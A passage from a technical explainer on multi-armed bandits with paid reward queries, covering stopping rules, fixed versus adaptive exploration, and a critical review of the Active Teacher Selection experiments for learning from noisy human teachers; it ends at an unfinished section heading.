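Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, derives the same constants by counting evidence, measured as the expected log-likelihood ratio between the truth and a rival hypothesis. A strategy needs about ln(T) units of evidence. When the gap is known, each pair of samples provides Δ² units on average, so a test that stops once it has enough evidence needs about ln(T)/Δ² pairs. If the test instead has a fixed length of n pairs, its error probability falls roughly as exp(−nΔ²/4), and reducing that to 1/T takes four times as many pairs.

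When the gap is unknown, the strategy also has to rule out that the two options are equally good. A fully sequential strategy samples the leading option so often that its average is known almost exactly, and each sample of the other option then supplies Δ²/2 of evidence. The strategy needs 2·ln(T)/Δ² such samples, and each loses Δ. If a strategy samples both options equally, both averages remain uncertain. The hardest possibility to rule out is then that both lie at the midpoint, and each sample supplies only Δ²/8 of evidence against it. This strategy needs 8·ln(T)/Δ² samples, and its regret is twice as large because half of them come from the worse option.

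Avoiding that loss doesn't require a decision after every sample. In *Double Explore-then-Commit*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020) add a second exploration phase. Their algorithm samples both options briefly, then picks the leader many times to estimate its average precisely. It then samples the rejected option until there is enough evidence to tell which is better, and commits permanently to that one. This matches the fully sequential constants, 1/2 and 2.

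All these constants describe very long horizons. When Balsubramani ran standard algorithms for up to 20,000 rounds on bandits built from movie ratings, the regret of those with the best long-run constants stayed below the theoretical limit at every horizon tested. The table is a better guide to how the designs rank than to their measured regret.

### A price on every answer

So far the agent has paid for exploration only by sometimes taking the worse action. Now add the query cost c of Krueger and colleagues, who first presented their work at a workshop in 2016. In the website example this could be the fee for a reviewer who judges how well the page served a visitor. Each pair of visitors in the trial now needs two paid answers:

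regret = (Δ + 2c)·n + Δ·(T − 2n)·P(wrong)

For 10,000 steps, the best fixed lengths are roughly:

| Gap | Price per answer | Best number of pairs | Chance of a wrong choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 283 | 0.9% | 73 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 95 | 8% | 374 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1,160 | 11% | 102 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3 | 48% | 244 |

The smaller gap calls for the longer trial when answers are free, but for almost no trial when each answer has a cost. In the second case, guessing without a trial at a gap of 0.05 has a regret of 250, and the best trial reduces that by only 6. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (2025) finds the same switch in a related problem, where the learner's penalty combines a cost per sample with the quality of its final choice. When the gap Δ is small, no method can have a penalty below Δ/4, and guessing without any samples has a penalty of only Δ/2.

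Stopping the trial based on the data still helps. At a gap of 0.2 and a question cost of 1, Wald's test with a suitable threshold needs about 77 pairs on average, compared with 95 for a trial of fixed length. The error rate falls from 8% to about 4%, and regret falls from 374 to about 240.

Paid answers also change how fast regret grows in the worst case. Telling two options apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. In an ordinary bandit each sample of the worse option loses Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ, while giving up and guessing loses about ΔT. The two are equal at Δ = 1/√T, where both come to √T. With paid answers, telling the options apart costs about c/Δ², which equals ΔT at Δ = (c/T)^(1/3). The regret at that gap is

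c^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

If the horizon T becomes 100 times longer, worst-case regret grows 10-fold in the ordinary bandit and about 22-fold when each query has a cost c. Krueger and colleagues took the exponent behind the second figure, 2/3, from the theory of partial monitoring, which studies decisions with incomplete feedback. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* that no algorithm can beat this rate in either T or c.

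They also showed that a number of labels fixed in advance is enough to reach it. Suppose a bandit algorithm's average regret per step after n labels is at most K/√n, for some constant K. Buying n labels and then continuing without any costs at most

c·n + T·K/√n

which is smallest at n = (TK/2c)^(2/3). A price eight times as high cuts the number of labels to a quarter. In the worst case, then, adaptive stopping can improve the constants but not the rate of growth. It has more to offer on problems that are easier than the worst case, and a designer rarely knows beforehand how easy a problem is.

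*The Cost of Information* extends the result to problems where the situation changes from round to round and an adversary may set the rewards. Even a small cost per observation makes worst-case regret grow at a faster rate. Free observations reduce the total cost, but they improve that rate only if their number exceeds a threshold.

### Why a one-step calculation stops too early

Standard bandit algorithms can't be used to decide when a query is worth its cost, c. UCB methods choose an action because it might be the best one, and Thompson sampling chooses the action that is best under one reward function drawn from the posterior. When queries are optional, the agent can take each action with or without observing its reward. Under any reward function, taking an action and observing its reward is worse by exactly c than taking the same action without observing it. An algorithm that only takes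 actions that could be the best will therefore never query.

A learner that asks only when the value of information from the next answer exceeds its cost c can stop too early. Suppose it has tried two options ten times each, and option A succeeded six times and option B four times. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, the learner's estimates are now 7/12 (58%) for A and 5/12 (42%) for B. Another success for B would raise its estimate to 46%, and another failure for A would lower A's to 54%. Neither would change which option the learner prefers, so the next answer is worth nothing by this measure, and the learner stops asking even if an answer costs a cent.

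But there is about a 20% chance that B is the better option. If the learner commits to A, its expected loss is about 0.02 successes per step, or about 200 over 10,000 steps. A few more answers could well change its choice, although no single answer can. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the learner has to consider the effect of several queries in a row.

In principle, the learner could compute the best plan exactly, but for K options with yes-or-no rewards over T steps, the number of possible states of knowledge grows as T^(2K), which is about 10¹⁶ for two options and 10,000 steps. The learner also cannot score each option separately and compare the scores, because the choice between two options can depend on the value of a third.

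### Rules for stopping

The approximation that Krueger and colleagues propose is the mind-changing cost heuristic. The learner estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best, and compares their price with what it stands to lose by committing now. It pays for an answer if

c·m < α·(expected regret of committing now)

where α is a setting that controls how readily it asks. The number of queries, m, is the smallest value over the rival options of

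2·((N + 1)·gap)²

rounded up, where N is the number of times the learner has observed the option and the gap is its current estimate. In the example above, N is 10 and the estimated gap is 1/6, so m is 7. With α = 1, the learner keeps asking as long as seven answers cost less than about 200, which means at any price below about 30. The one-step calculation put the value of asking at zero.

In a simulation with six options, 10,000 steps and a query cost of 2, Krueger and colleagues compared this rule with a preset stopping time. The rule had slightly lower regret on average and was much less sensitive to the choice of α than the preset method was to the choice of stopping time. It was never quite the best of the adaptive methods, but its performance held up better across different query costs.

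Tucker and colleagues build a rule around the point at which a question stops being worth its price. The learner keeps a confidence interval for each option and stops in either of two cases: when it knows which option is best, or when no option can plausibly beat its current choice by more than

w = (8c·ln(2kT/δ)/T)^(1/3)

where k is the number of options and δ the probability that an interval is wrong. For two options with rewards between 0 and 1, a price of 1, 10,000 steps and δ = 5%, w is about 0.22. Settling a gap of that size could take about 2,200 labels, and choosing wrongly would cost about as much in lost reward. Without the second condition, the rule did about as well on large gaps but much worse on small ones, because the learner kept paying to separate options that were nearly equal.

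In the extreme case, two options are equally good, so no number of answers will show which is better, and a learner that keeps asking until it knows will never stop. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that problems with several equally good best options have different query requirements from problems with a single best option, a distinction that does not arise in the ordinary bandit.

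Tucker and colleagues also found in their experiments that the mind-changing heuristic commits earlier than their own rules and picks the wrong option much more often. Their rules do better on larger gaps and longer horizons. On small gaps and short horizons, the heuristic's mistakes hardly matter, and it can outperform their rules.

Collecting a preset number of labels led to the same regret whatever the gap, and the results varied little between runs. But the comparison put this method at a disadvantage, because Tucker and colleagues took K from a worst-case guarantee, which requires about 3,500 labels for two options and 10,000 steps (again with δ = 5%). A designer with a rough idea of the gap would have collected far fewer.

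Prices can also differ between questions, for instance between checking a short factual answer and checking a long proof. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, measure how much each inferior option x contributes to the difficulty of a problem by

(Δ(x) + c(x)) / Δ(x)²

Ignoring constants, the loss from ruling out an option is the number of samples needed to reject it times the reward and fees lost per sample. At a gap of 0.2, a price of 1 per sample raises this loss from 5 to 30. If the options resemble each other, the learner can avoid some of the loss by asking about a cheap option and inferring the value of a similar, more expensive one. The simpler algorithm stops when the highest possible value of any rival exceeds the lowest possible value of the current choice by no more than a set margin.

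### Rewards that no choice affects

In a problem with many steps, the agent may pass through hundreds of situations, and for each it has to decide whether the reward there is worth learning. Some are unavoidable. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so any reward attached to that board adds the same amount to every strategy, and the agent should never ask about it. The cherry in the example from Lindner and colleagues cancels out for the same reason, because it lies on both of the robot's routes.

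Krueger and colleagues turned this into a rule for how often to query each action in each situation:

number of queries = k·E·VOI / c

E is the number of episodes (complete runs of the task) that remain, and k is a setting that controls how readily the agent asks. VOI is the estimated gain per episode from knowing the reward in a given situation. The software estimates it by drawing possible environments from the posterior and comparing an agent that knows the reward with one that doesn't. With 4,096 episodes left, k = 1 and a gain of 0.01 per episode, the agent makes about 41 queries if each one deducts 1 from its total reward, and about 4 if each deducts 10. If the agent can't avoid the situation, the gain is zero, so it makes no queries.

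Krueger and colleagues tested the rule in a corridor that forks only at its far end, where only the last two states are worth querying. There it beat methods that query every state equally often. In a plain chain of ten states with the reward at the end, the rule led to too many queries, and a different approach did better. That approach simulates the whole run for several possible numbers of queries per state, picks the best number, and repeats the calculation before each episode. When queries in the chain carried a high penalty, an agent that never queried also did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic starting beliefs, and they don't present these small tests as a rigorous comparison.

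### Why the last question can be final

Garivier and colleagues showed that permanently committing to a single action doubles the regret. But for bandits with paid answers, Schur and colleagues proved that the learner loses nothing by asking all its questions first and then committing to one action.

Their proof rearranges the schedule of an arbitrary strategy. Suppose a strategy asks on days 1, 5 and 9 and acts without asking on the other days. A second strategy asks the same questions on days 1, 2 and 3. The answers follow the same distribution, because the rewards don't drift and the first strategy got no information on the days in between. The second strategy then picks an action at random from the list of those the first would have taken without asking, and repeats it on all the remaining days. Its expected reward equals the average over that list, so it does as well as the first.

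The two results are consistent because they differ in what the learner sees after it commits. The company with two layouts sees its profits whether or not it is running a trial, so if it commits, it ignores evidence that could have corrected a mistake. An agent that incurs a cost for each answer sees no rewards once it stops asking, so it loses no evidence by committing. As Krueger and colleagues argue, a day without a question leaves the agent with the same knowledge and less time to use it. A question that isn't worth its cost today will therefore be worth even less later.

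This result doesn't justify a fixed exploration budget, because the stopping time in the proof depends on the answers. A run of clear answers ends the questions early, and a run of confusing ones prolongs them. The learner may also use each answer to choose which option to ask about next. A fixed budget correctly puts questions before action, but it determines when the questions will end before the learner has received any answers.

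### When questions become worth asking again

The argument for a final last question assumes that nothing changes after it except the time left. Several things can change.

The agent may learn something, without asking a question, that affects which answers matter. For example, it becomes worth asking "pear or plum?" once the fruit-fetching robot finds that the apples have run out. In the conference example, the system sees what each conference publishes by recommending it. If a new conference publishes mostly theory, it then matters whether the student likes theory. Freedman and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive questioning in a setting of this kind.

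An agent that can learn without asking questions may also have reason to postpone its first one. Krueger and colleagues point out that the best plan is sometimes to explore how the environment works before asking about any rewards, so that the questions concern places the agent can reach. A questioning phase at the start would use up part of the budget before the agent knows which places those are.

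New situations have a similar effect. A content moderation system may be sure about spam and then meet a kind of message it has never seen. Tucker and colleagues designed a rule for this case that buys a label for the current situation if

(T − t)·(W before − W after) > c

where t is the current step and W is the largest uncertainty the learner could face about any option's value. Their model is linear, so its uncertainty depends on which cases have labels and not on what the labels were. The learner can therefore work out how much a label will reduce W before paying for it. It may skip a hundred familiar cases and then ask about the next one.

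In a test on records from Yahoo's front page, the learner had to choose one of 20 news articles for each visitor. The rule did as well as a regression model trained on all the data with no penalty for using labels. A learner that requested a fixed number of labels did much worse because it requested more than it needed. As in the simpler experiment, though, that number came from a worst-case formula, so the result doesn't show how well a well-chosen fixed number would have done. A learner can also create new situations for itself, because its policy moves away from the behaviour people have labelled as it improves.

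The system may stay in use longer than its designers planned. In the rule above, the value of a label is proportional to the remaining time, T − t, so extending the horizon can make more questions worth asking, even without new information. When the horizon is unknown, Tucker and colleagues start with a short one and double it whenever the system runs past it, keeping the old data each time. This did no harm in their tests.

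Finally, the person's interests may change. The doctoral student may move from computer vision to robotics, and her old answers would then no longer describe what she wants. If her interests have a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing on any given day, the probability that they haven't changed after 1,000 days is 37%. The learner's uncertainty therefore grows while it isn't asking, so waiting can make a question more valuable.

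*Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts* (2026) analyses plans in which rewards differ between the two phases. It splits the change into a part that preserves the ranking of the options and a part that alters it. For example, if every conference becomes half as useful to the student, the ranking stays the same. Only a change in the ranking can turn a correct commitment into a mistake, and an agent that has stopped asking cannot detect such a change.

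### The practical case for fixed phases

The calculations so far treat answers as instantaneous, but a strategy that waits for each answer before choosing the next question can be very slow. At seven minutes per comparison, 10,000 comparisons done one after another take about 49 days of uninterrupted work. A hundred annotators working in parallel finish in under 12 hours, but most of the questions then have to be sent out before most of the answers come back.

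Some answers also take a long time to arrive, no matter how many people are available. Jin and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, where doctors can observe a treatment's outcome only after a set period, and treating patients one at a time would take far too long. An agent may act much faster than any person can respond. Keeping someone on call to answer at unpredictable moments has its own cost, which Krueger and colleagues leave out of their basic model.

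Finishing early can be worthwhile even when answers are quick. Qin and Russo (2024) observe that people who run adaptive experiments want good results during the experiment but also want to end it soon, so that everyone can have the better treatment. Regret within the experiment measures only part of what they want.

A fixed phase is also simpler. The designer can hire annotators for a known period, write one set of instructions, and check the data before any policy trains on it. The method of Tucker and colleagues for choosing a fixed number of labels works with many existing bandit algorithms and needs no new analysis for each one. An adaptive stopping rule depends on the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty, and a learner that underestimates its uncertainty will stop too soon.

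A designer can get much of the benefit of adaptive stopping by collecting labels in a few large rounds and using each round's results to decide whether to run another. Jin and colleagues prove that, for two options with free rewards, a number of rounds that does not grow with the horizon is enough to match the long-run regret of a strategy that can adapt after every step.

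## An experiment comparing adaptive questions with fixed exploration periods

Freedman and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive questioning on simulated versions of their conference problem. They first published the experiment in 2023, as *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and revised the paper for a journal in 2026. Their adaptive agent, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), collected more reward than agents that explored for a fixed period, and it estimated the relevance of papers more accurately. But ATS also had access to a better teacher than the other agents did, and the experiment appears to have counted reward in a way that heavily penalised long exploration, so it is hard to tell how much ATS gained from choosing when to ask.

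### The hidden utility bandit

The conference problem is one case of the hidden utility bandit, which has these parts:

- **Items** (types of paper), whose utilities the agent never sees.
- **Arms** (conferences), each of which yields items with fixed but unknown probabilities.
- **Teachers** (professors), each with a known rationality parameter β and a known price per query.
- **A query profile**, which gives the probability that a question will concern a particular pair of items.
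- **A discount factor γ** between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now.

The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of utilities, minus what it pays for answers. It cannot choose which pair to ask about. All the teachers have the same utilities and differ only in reliability and price.

Ordinary RLHF treats all answers as if one person had given them. Freedman and colleagues point out that three well-known language model projects did this even though their annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons.

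In the paper's example, which uses the names of real AI conferences but invented numbers, application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1:

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

To find the best conference, the system has to learn roughly how much better application papers are than the other two types, not just how the three types rank. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, they would still rank first, but ICLR's expected relevance would fall to 5.0 and ICML's to 5.2.

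### How the adaptive agent plans

ATS treats the bandit as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. The hidden state consists of the utilities and the probabilities with which each arm yields each item. The state never changes; only the agent's beliefs about it do. The reward for an action a is

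R(a) = Σᵢ U(i)·D(i | a) if a is an arm, and −f(a) if a is a teacher

where D(i | a) is the probability that arm a yields item i and f(a) is the teacher's price. The agent's observations are the items it pulls and the teachers' choices.

Solving a POMDP exactly is usually out of reach, so ATS uses an approximate planner called POMCPOW. At each step it works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a possible state from the current beliefs, for example one in which application papers are worth 8 and ICLR publishes mostly those.
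2. Simulate a series of actions and observations in that state, building a tree of possible futures.
3. At the edge of the tree, estimate the rest of the reward with a simple rule, called a rollout policy.
4. Repeat many times, then take the first action with the highest average return.
5. Update the beliefs with the real observation and plan again.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) developed POMCPOW in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* because a simpler planner could fail however long it ran. Each branch of that planner's tree ended up with a single possible state, which left no uncertainty to resolve, so asking a question there looked pointless. POMCPOW keeps several possible states in a branch and weights each by how well it explains the simulated observation.

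Freedman and colleagues also compared three rollout policies: taking random actions, pulling random arms, and always pulling the arm that currently looks best. The last worked best, probably because it is closest to what the agent will do, but it assumes that the agent learns nothing more beyond the edge of the tree.

With enough simulations per step, ATS converges to the best possible action given its beliefs. Freedman and colleagues have no bound on how many simulations that takes, so they rely on experiments to show that a practical number is enough.

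### The agents with a fixed exploration period

The comparison agents, called Naive[T], explore for T steps and then commit. While exploring, they flip a coin at each step to choose between a random arm and a question. They estimate how often each arm yields each item by counting, and they turn the teacher's choices into utilities by inverting the Bradley-Terry rule:

U(i) − U(j) = ln[ P / (1 − P) ] / β

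where P is the fraction of answers that preferred i to j. Freedman and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the truth as T goes to infinity, but that says little about any particular T.

The experiment used 20 conference problems with different relevance scores and mixes of papers, and ran each agent 25 times on each problem for 1,000 steps. The fixed exploration period, T, was 50, 100 or 200 steps. The three professors had β = 0, 0.01 and 50. Asking a professor carried no penalty, except that the system gave up a recommendation to do so. ATS could ask any of the three, while the naive agents learned from the professor with β = 0.01.

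ATS earned the most discounted reward. It found the best conference about as often as Naive[100] and Naive[200], and more often than the other agents. After 1,000 steps, it had the most accurate estimates of the relevance scores and of each conference's value. The naive agents asked at about half of all steps until T and then stopped. ATS asked less often at the start but kept asking occasionally throughout.

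Even the successful agents were often wrong. Freedman and colleagues report that these agents recommended the best conference about three times as often as an agent choosing at random among all six actions, which implies a rate of about 50%. They also report that the agents did so about twice as often as one choosing at random among the three conferences, which implies about 67%.

### A teacher who is almost guessing

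With β = 0.01, a professor comparing two types of paper that differ by 10 points picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or 52.5%. For application and benchmark papers, which differ by 3 points in the example, the probability is 50.75%.

Naive[200] asks about 100 questions, or about 33 for each of the three pairs. Even with a gap of 10, the majority of 33 answers favours the better type only about 61% of the time, and with a gap of 3 this falls to about 53%. Ordering a single pair correctly with 95% probability would take about 1,080 answers at a gap of 10, more than the number of steps in the whole run.

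Estimates of the size of a gap are even less precise. Their standard error is about 2/(β√n), which is 35 points for 33 answers, while the scores in the example run from 1 to 8. Taken literally, the pseudocode would increase this error, because it picks one of the three professors at random for each question but uses only the middle professor's answers in the final calculation. That would leave about 11 answers per pair and a standard error of 60 points.

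So the accuracy results mostly compare a learner that could consult a nearly perfect professor with learners that depended on a nearly random one. The results would probably be similar if all the learners had asked their questions on the same days.

The naive agents' success at finding the best conference is harder to explain. With answers this noisy, they should have done only slightly better than chance, yet Freedman and colleagues report that Naive[100] and Naive[200] did about as well as ATS. Perhaps the agents received better information in the code than the paper describes.

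The paper also contains two formulas for the number of queries a learner needs, but neither is usable as written. The upper limit is r(1 − p)/(pκ), where r is the number of correct answers required, p is the least reliable teacher's accuracy and κ is the desired confidence. This limit falls as κ rises, so a learner would need fewer queries to be more confident. In the proof of the lower limit, Freedman and colleagues divide an inequality by the logarithm of 1 − p, which is negative, without reversing the inequality's direction. With three items, p = 0.525 and κ = 0.95, the resulting formula gives a minimum of −2.4 queries.

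### Most of the reward comes early

Discounting makes an early loss weigh much more than a late one. Freedman and colleagues give a discount factor of 0.99 for two companion experiments on the same kind of problem, but do not state one for the main comparison. If it was also 0.99, the steps after step 200 carried about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰) of the total weight.

The example problem shows what this does to a fixed exploration period. A random recommendation is worth 5.13 on average, and half the exploration steps are questions worth nothing, so exploring earns 2.57 per step. Always recommending ICLR would earn 6.6. The table gives each agent's expected reward as a share of that maximum, depending on which conference it commits to:

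| Exploration steps | ICLR, γ = 0.99 | ICML, γ = 0.99 | ICLR, no discount | ICML, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76% | 67% | 97% | 83% |
| 100 | 61% | 56% | 94% | 80% |
| 200 | 47% | 45% | 88% | 76% |

With discounting, an agent that explores for 200 steps and then makes the right choice forever gets less than half the possible reward. An agent that never asks anything and recommends conferences at random gets 78%, more than any of the naive agents could. Committing to ICML instead of ICLR after 200 steps lowers the reward by only two percentage points, so an adaptive agent would gain almost nothing by correcting this mistake later.

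Without discounting, the same mistake loses 12 points, about as many as the entire exploration period. A test of whether a system should keep asking questions would need to weight later steps this heavily. In the reported comparison, ATS probably earned more mainly because it spent fewer early steps asking and exploring at random.

The naive agents also estimate how often each conference publishes each type of paper, but they do this only at step T and ignore every paper they see afterwards. With T = 50, the estimates are based on about eight papers from each conference. An agent could stop asking professors at step 50 and still update its estimates with the papers its recommendations turn up.

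### Choosing when and choosing whom

Freedman and colleagues compared two versions of ATS to separate the effect of choosing a professor from the effect of choosing when to ask. In specific selection, the agent chooses both when to ask and which professor to ask. In general selection, it chooses only when to ask, and a random professor answers. Specific selection earned more reward throughout. With general selection, the agent pulled all the arms about equally often and usually failed to find the best one.

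Adaptive timing alone did worse at finding the best conference than the naive agents reportedly did with a fixed schedule. This result supports choosing teachers carefully and, if anything, counts against the idea that good timing made ATS successful.

It's unclear why asking random professors caused such trouble. One guesses, one does slightly better than guessing and one is nearly always right, so on average they pick the better paper type about two-thirds of the time. At that rate, about 22 answers on each pair would give the right order with 95% probability. That is about 65 questions in all, which would fit in a run of 1,000 steps.

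ATS may have stopped asking questions too soon. It looks more than one question ahead, but only as far as its tree extends, and the rollout assumes no further learning, so it can undervalue a long series of questions, much as a one-step calculation does. With specific selection, a shallow tree is enough because one answer from the best professor settles a pair. Freedman and colleagues don't test this explanation. They attribute the difference to being able to choose a teacher, which allows more informative questions.

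### Why a less reliable teacher can be more informative

The most reliable professor isn't always the best one to ask. Suppose the system knows that application papers are better than benchmark papers but not whether the gap is 1 or 3 points, and considers both equally likely. The table shows how often teachers with different values of β would choose "application", and how much one answer tells the system about the gap:

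| β | "Application" if the gap is 1 | "Application" if the gap is 3 | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 50.75% | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 0.07 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

The teacher with β = 50 gives the same answer whether the gap is small or large. The teacher with β = 1 makes a mistake about once in four questions if the gap is small and once in 21 if it is large, so its error rate indicates the size of the gap.

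*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) gives a rule for choosing which teacher to ask. For each available teacher, the learner computes the expected error of its beliefs after one more answer from that teacher, then asks the teacher with the lowest expected error. It can measure error as the expected squared distance between its beliefs and the true reward weights, or as log loss, which is higher when its beliefs give the true weights less probability.

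Which teacher is more informative depends on what the learner already believes. If the learner doesn't know which of two items is better, or its beliefs about the gap between them are very spread out, a reliable teacher's answers rule out more possibilities. Once the learner is fairly sure which item is better and its remaining uncertainty is narrow, it learns more about the size of the gap from a less reliable teacher.

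The paper tests the rule on restaurant recommendations, where cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options each have an unknown weight. The experiment used 21 simulated teachers, with β spread evenly from 0 to 4, and 100 runs of 100 random questions. Choosing teachers by either measure of expected error beat always asking the most reliable one, asking a random one, and always asking one with β = 1. The chosen β started high and fell during a run, as the learner moved from working out which restaurants were better to working out by how much.

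The advantage depends partly on the measure of error. If the learner doubles every weight, the same restaurant still ranks first. An answer that only helps estimate the overall scale of the weights therefore makes them more accurate but doesn't improve a recommendation. In the conference problem, however, the sizes of gaps matter because each conference offers a mixture of papers and the system has to weigh one gap against another.

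Even there, the professor with β = 0.01 is too unreliable to help much. Freedman and colleagues use this professor to illustrate the value of noisy teachers, and they are right in principle that its answers carry information the most accurate professor's don't. But it takes about 40,000 answers for the difference between choice rates of 50.75% and 50.25% to reach twice its standard error. A professor with β = 1 would provide about 4,000 times as much information per answer.

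A better question would also avoid the problem. If the system could ask the most reliable professor to compare ICLR's whole mix of papers with ICML's, one answer would settle which to recommend. But the hidden utility bandit only allows questions about pairs of single items, and this experiment chooses the pairs at random, so the system has to infer from the noise in a teacher's answers what a well-chosen question could reveal with fewer queries.

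### When reliability is unknown

To learn from a teacher's mistakes, the agent needs to know how often that teacher makes them. ATS takes each β as given, but Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it beforehand. If every teacher compares the same two items many times, each teacher's choice rate P gives

β × gap = ln[ P / (1 − P) ]

The gap is the same for every teacher, so this determines their reliabilities relative to one another, and one known gap fixes the scale. In a simulation with β = 0.01 and β = 1, the researchers collected data with a random policy for 1,000 steps and rescaled the estimates so that the larger was 1. The mean squared error over 100 simulations was 0.061. They consider this accurate, but its square root is about 0.25, which is 25 times the smaller β. An estimate with that much error can distinguish a careful teacher from a careless one, but not a teacher with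 β = 0.01 from one with β = 0.1, who gives far more information.

Overestimating β is riskier than underestimating it. If a learner assumes β = 50 and two options differ by one point in utility, it assigns a wrong answer a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰, so a single slip practically rules out the true utilities. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and Zurek (2022) found in simulations and a user study that assuming too much rationality can make the learned reward much worse. Fitting β to people's choices helped even when their mistakes were systematic and the Bradley-Terry rule described their choices poorly.

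A single β may also be too simple a description of a teacher. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's *The Expertise Problem* (2022) points out that a person can judge one part of a task well and another poorly. A theory professor might be reliable on theory papers and close to guessing on papers about applications, but the hidden utility bandit gives that professor the same β for every pair.

### Testing vaccines

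Freedman and colleagues also applied ATS to a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial. The arms are Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine. The items are a patient's symptoms, with utilities of 8 for none, 3 for a cough and 0.5 for a fever. The "teachers" are medical tests: a symptom survey, an antigen test and an RT-PCR laboratory test, in increasing order of accuracy and price. At each step the agent either assigns a patient to one of the three arms or runs a test.

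ATS and an agent that picked arms at random both earned high reward. The random agent earned slightly more, but it never ran a test, so it never identified the best vaccine. The naive agents identified the best vaccine but spent too many steps testing. Freedman and colleagues treat earning high reward and finding the best vaccine as the two goals of the trial, and only ATS achieved both.

However, an agent that never asked questions earned the most utility during the trial, which is the bandit's own measure of performance. Vaccine A has an expected utility of 7.5, Vaccine B 5.75 and no vaccine 5.0, so choosing at random earns an average of 6.08 per step, or 81% of the maximum. ATS earned slightly less. If a hospital then gave Vaccine A to many more people, the benefit of knowing which vaccine works would easily outweigh the difference, but the simulation ends at 1,000 steps and doesn't count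 those patients.

In this case study, Freedman and colleagues say they multiplied prices of $1.20, $42 and $62 by 0.05, but the prices they list (0.006, 0.21 and 0.31) correspond to 0.005. At the listed prices, the money hardly matters, because a laboratory test costs 0.31, while a step spent testing gives up as much as 7.5 by not vaccinating anyone.

The tests' reliabilities are probably wrong too. The listed values of β range from 0.36 for the survey to 2.54 for the laboratory test, which imply accuracies of 59% and 93% for a utility gap of 1. If the simulation used these values with the gap of 7.5 between the best and worst symptoms, even the survey was right 94% of the time, and the two better tests were nearly perfect. The case shows how to set up a medical problem as a hidden utility bandit, but it is weak evidence about how well ATS would work with real tests.

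### Prices and late questions

In another experiment on the conference problems, Freedman and colleagues set the costs of the three professors' answers at 1, 2 and 3, then multiplied these costs by different factors. As the costs rose, ATS asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference, and performed slightly worse overall. At the original costs, the total cost of asking a question in the example problem is at most 45% higher than if answers were free, because asking already means giving up a recommendation worth up to 6.6.

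Even when asking questions carried a penalty, ATS had no fixed time to stop asking them. Late questions can be worthwhile in this experiment because every recommendation reveals a paper.

Suppose the system knows that application papers are best and theory papers worst, but not by how much. ICLR publishes 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, so whether it is better than ICML depends on the sizes of the gaps. If the other 20% were benchmark papers instead, ICLR would be better whatever the sizes, and the system would have no reason to ask about them. The system can learn what ICLR publishes only by recommending it, and after five papers there is still a 33% chance that it hasn't seen a theory paper. A system that asks all its questions in the first few days may therefore ask them before it knows which ones matter.

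The late questions in this experiment may not have helped. The most accurate professor could have revealed the ranking almost at once, since random questions cover all three pairs after 5.5 questions on average. After that, mostly the sizes of the gaps remain uncertain, and only the professor with β = 0.01 gives any information about them, far too little to be useful within 1,000 steps. Some late questions may be accidents of the planner, which compares actions by random simulation and will sometimes choose a question that is slightly worse than a recommendation.

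A direct test would compare ATS with a version that can't ask questions after step 200. Both agents would have the same teachers and planner, and both would keep learning from the papers they see. Freedman and colleagues report no such comparison. Their results show that ATS kept asking questions and that the naive agents didn't, but not how much reward the later answers added.

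## Why learning stalls when the questions end

Asking for feedback late in training is worthwhile only if learning suffers without it, which can happen in three ways. First, a learner that has stopped asking questions can't correct mistakes in its estimate of the reward. Second, training may lead the policy to behaviour that nobody has labelled, where the reward model's errors go unchecked. Third, the learner may have used its questions on behaviour that its policy no longer produces, so it stops improving before the budget runs out. All three problems can produce the same flat learning curve, but they call for different remedies.

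### Frozen beliefs

After three "apple" answers, the learner that didn't know whether apples or bananas were worth more gave a probability of 0.95 to the reward function that favours apples. Suppose it now stops asking and reaches for an apple at every step, and 90% of its attempts succeed. The success rate is the same under both reward functions, so the probability is still 0.95 after 10,000 steps. If bananas are worth more, the learner never finds out, and the 5% chance of this gives it an expected loss of more than 400 over those steps.

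A learner's behaviour can still improve after its beliefs about the reward stop changing. It can get better at reaching for apples, for example, and its performance can rise until its policy is the best one for the estimated reward. Ending the questions does no harm if that estimate is right about the choices that matter. The estimate is more likely to be wrong about them when a one-step stopping rule has ended the questions too early.

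Some environments also contain hints about the reward. Christiano and colleagues noticed that simulated episodes usually end when the agent dies or falls over, which reveals something about the task even if the agent sees no rewards. They removed these endings so that human feedback was the agent's only guidance. A learner could keep using such hints after its last question, but only if its designer has specified how they relate to the reward.

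### Behaviour that nobody labelled

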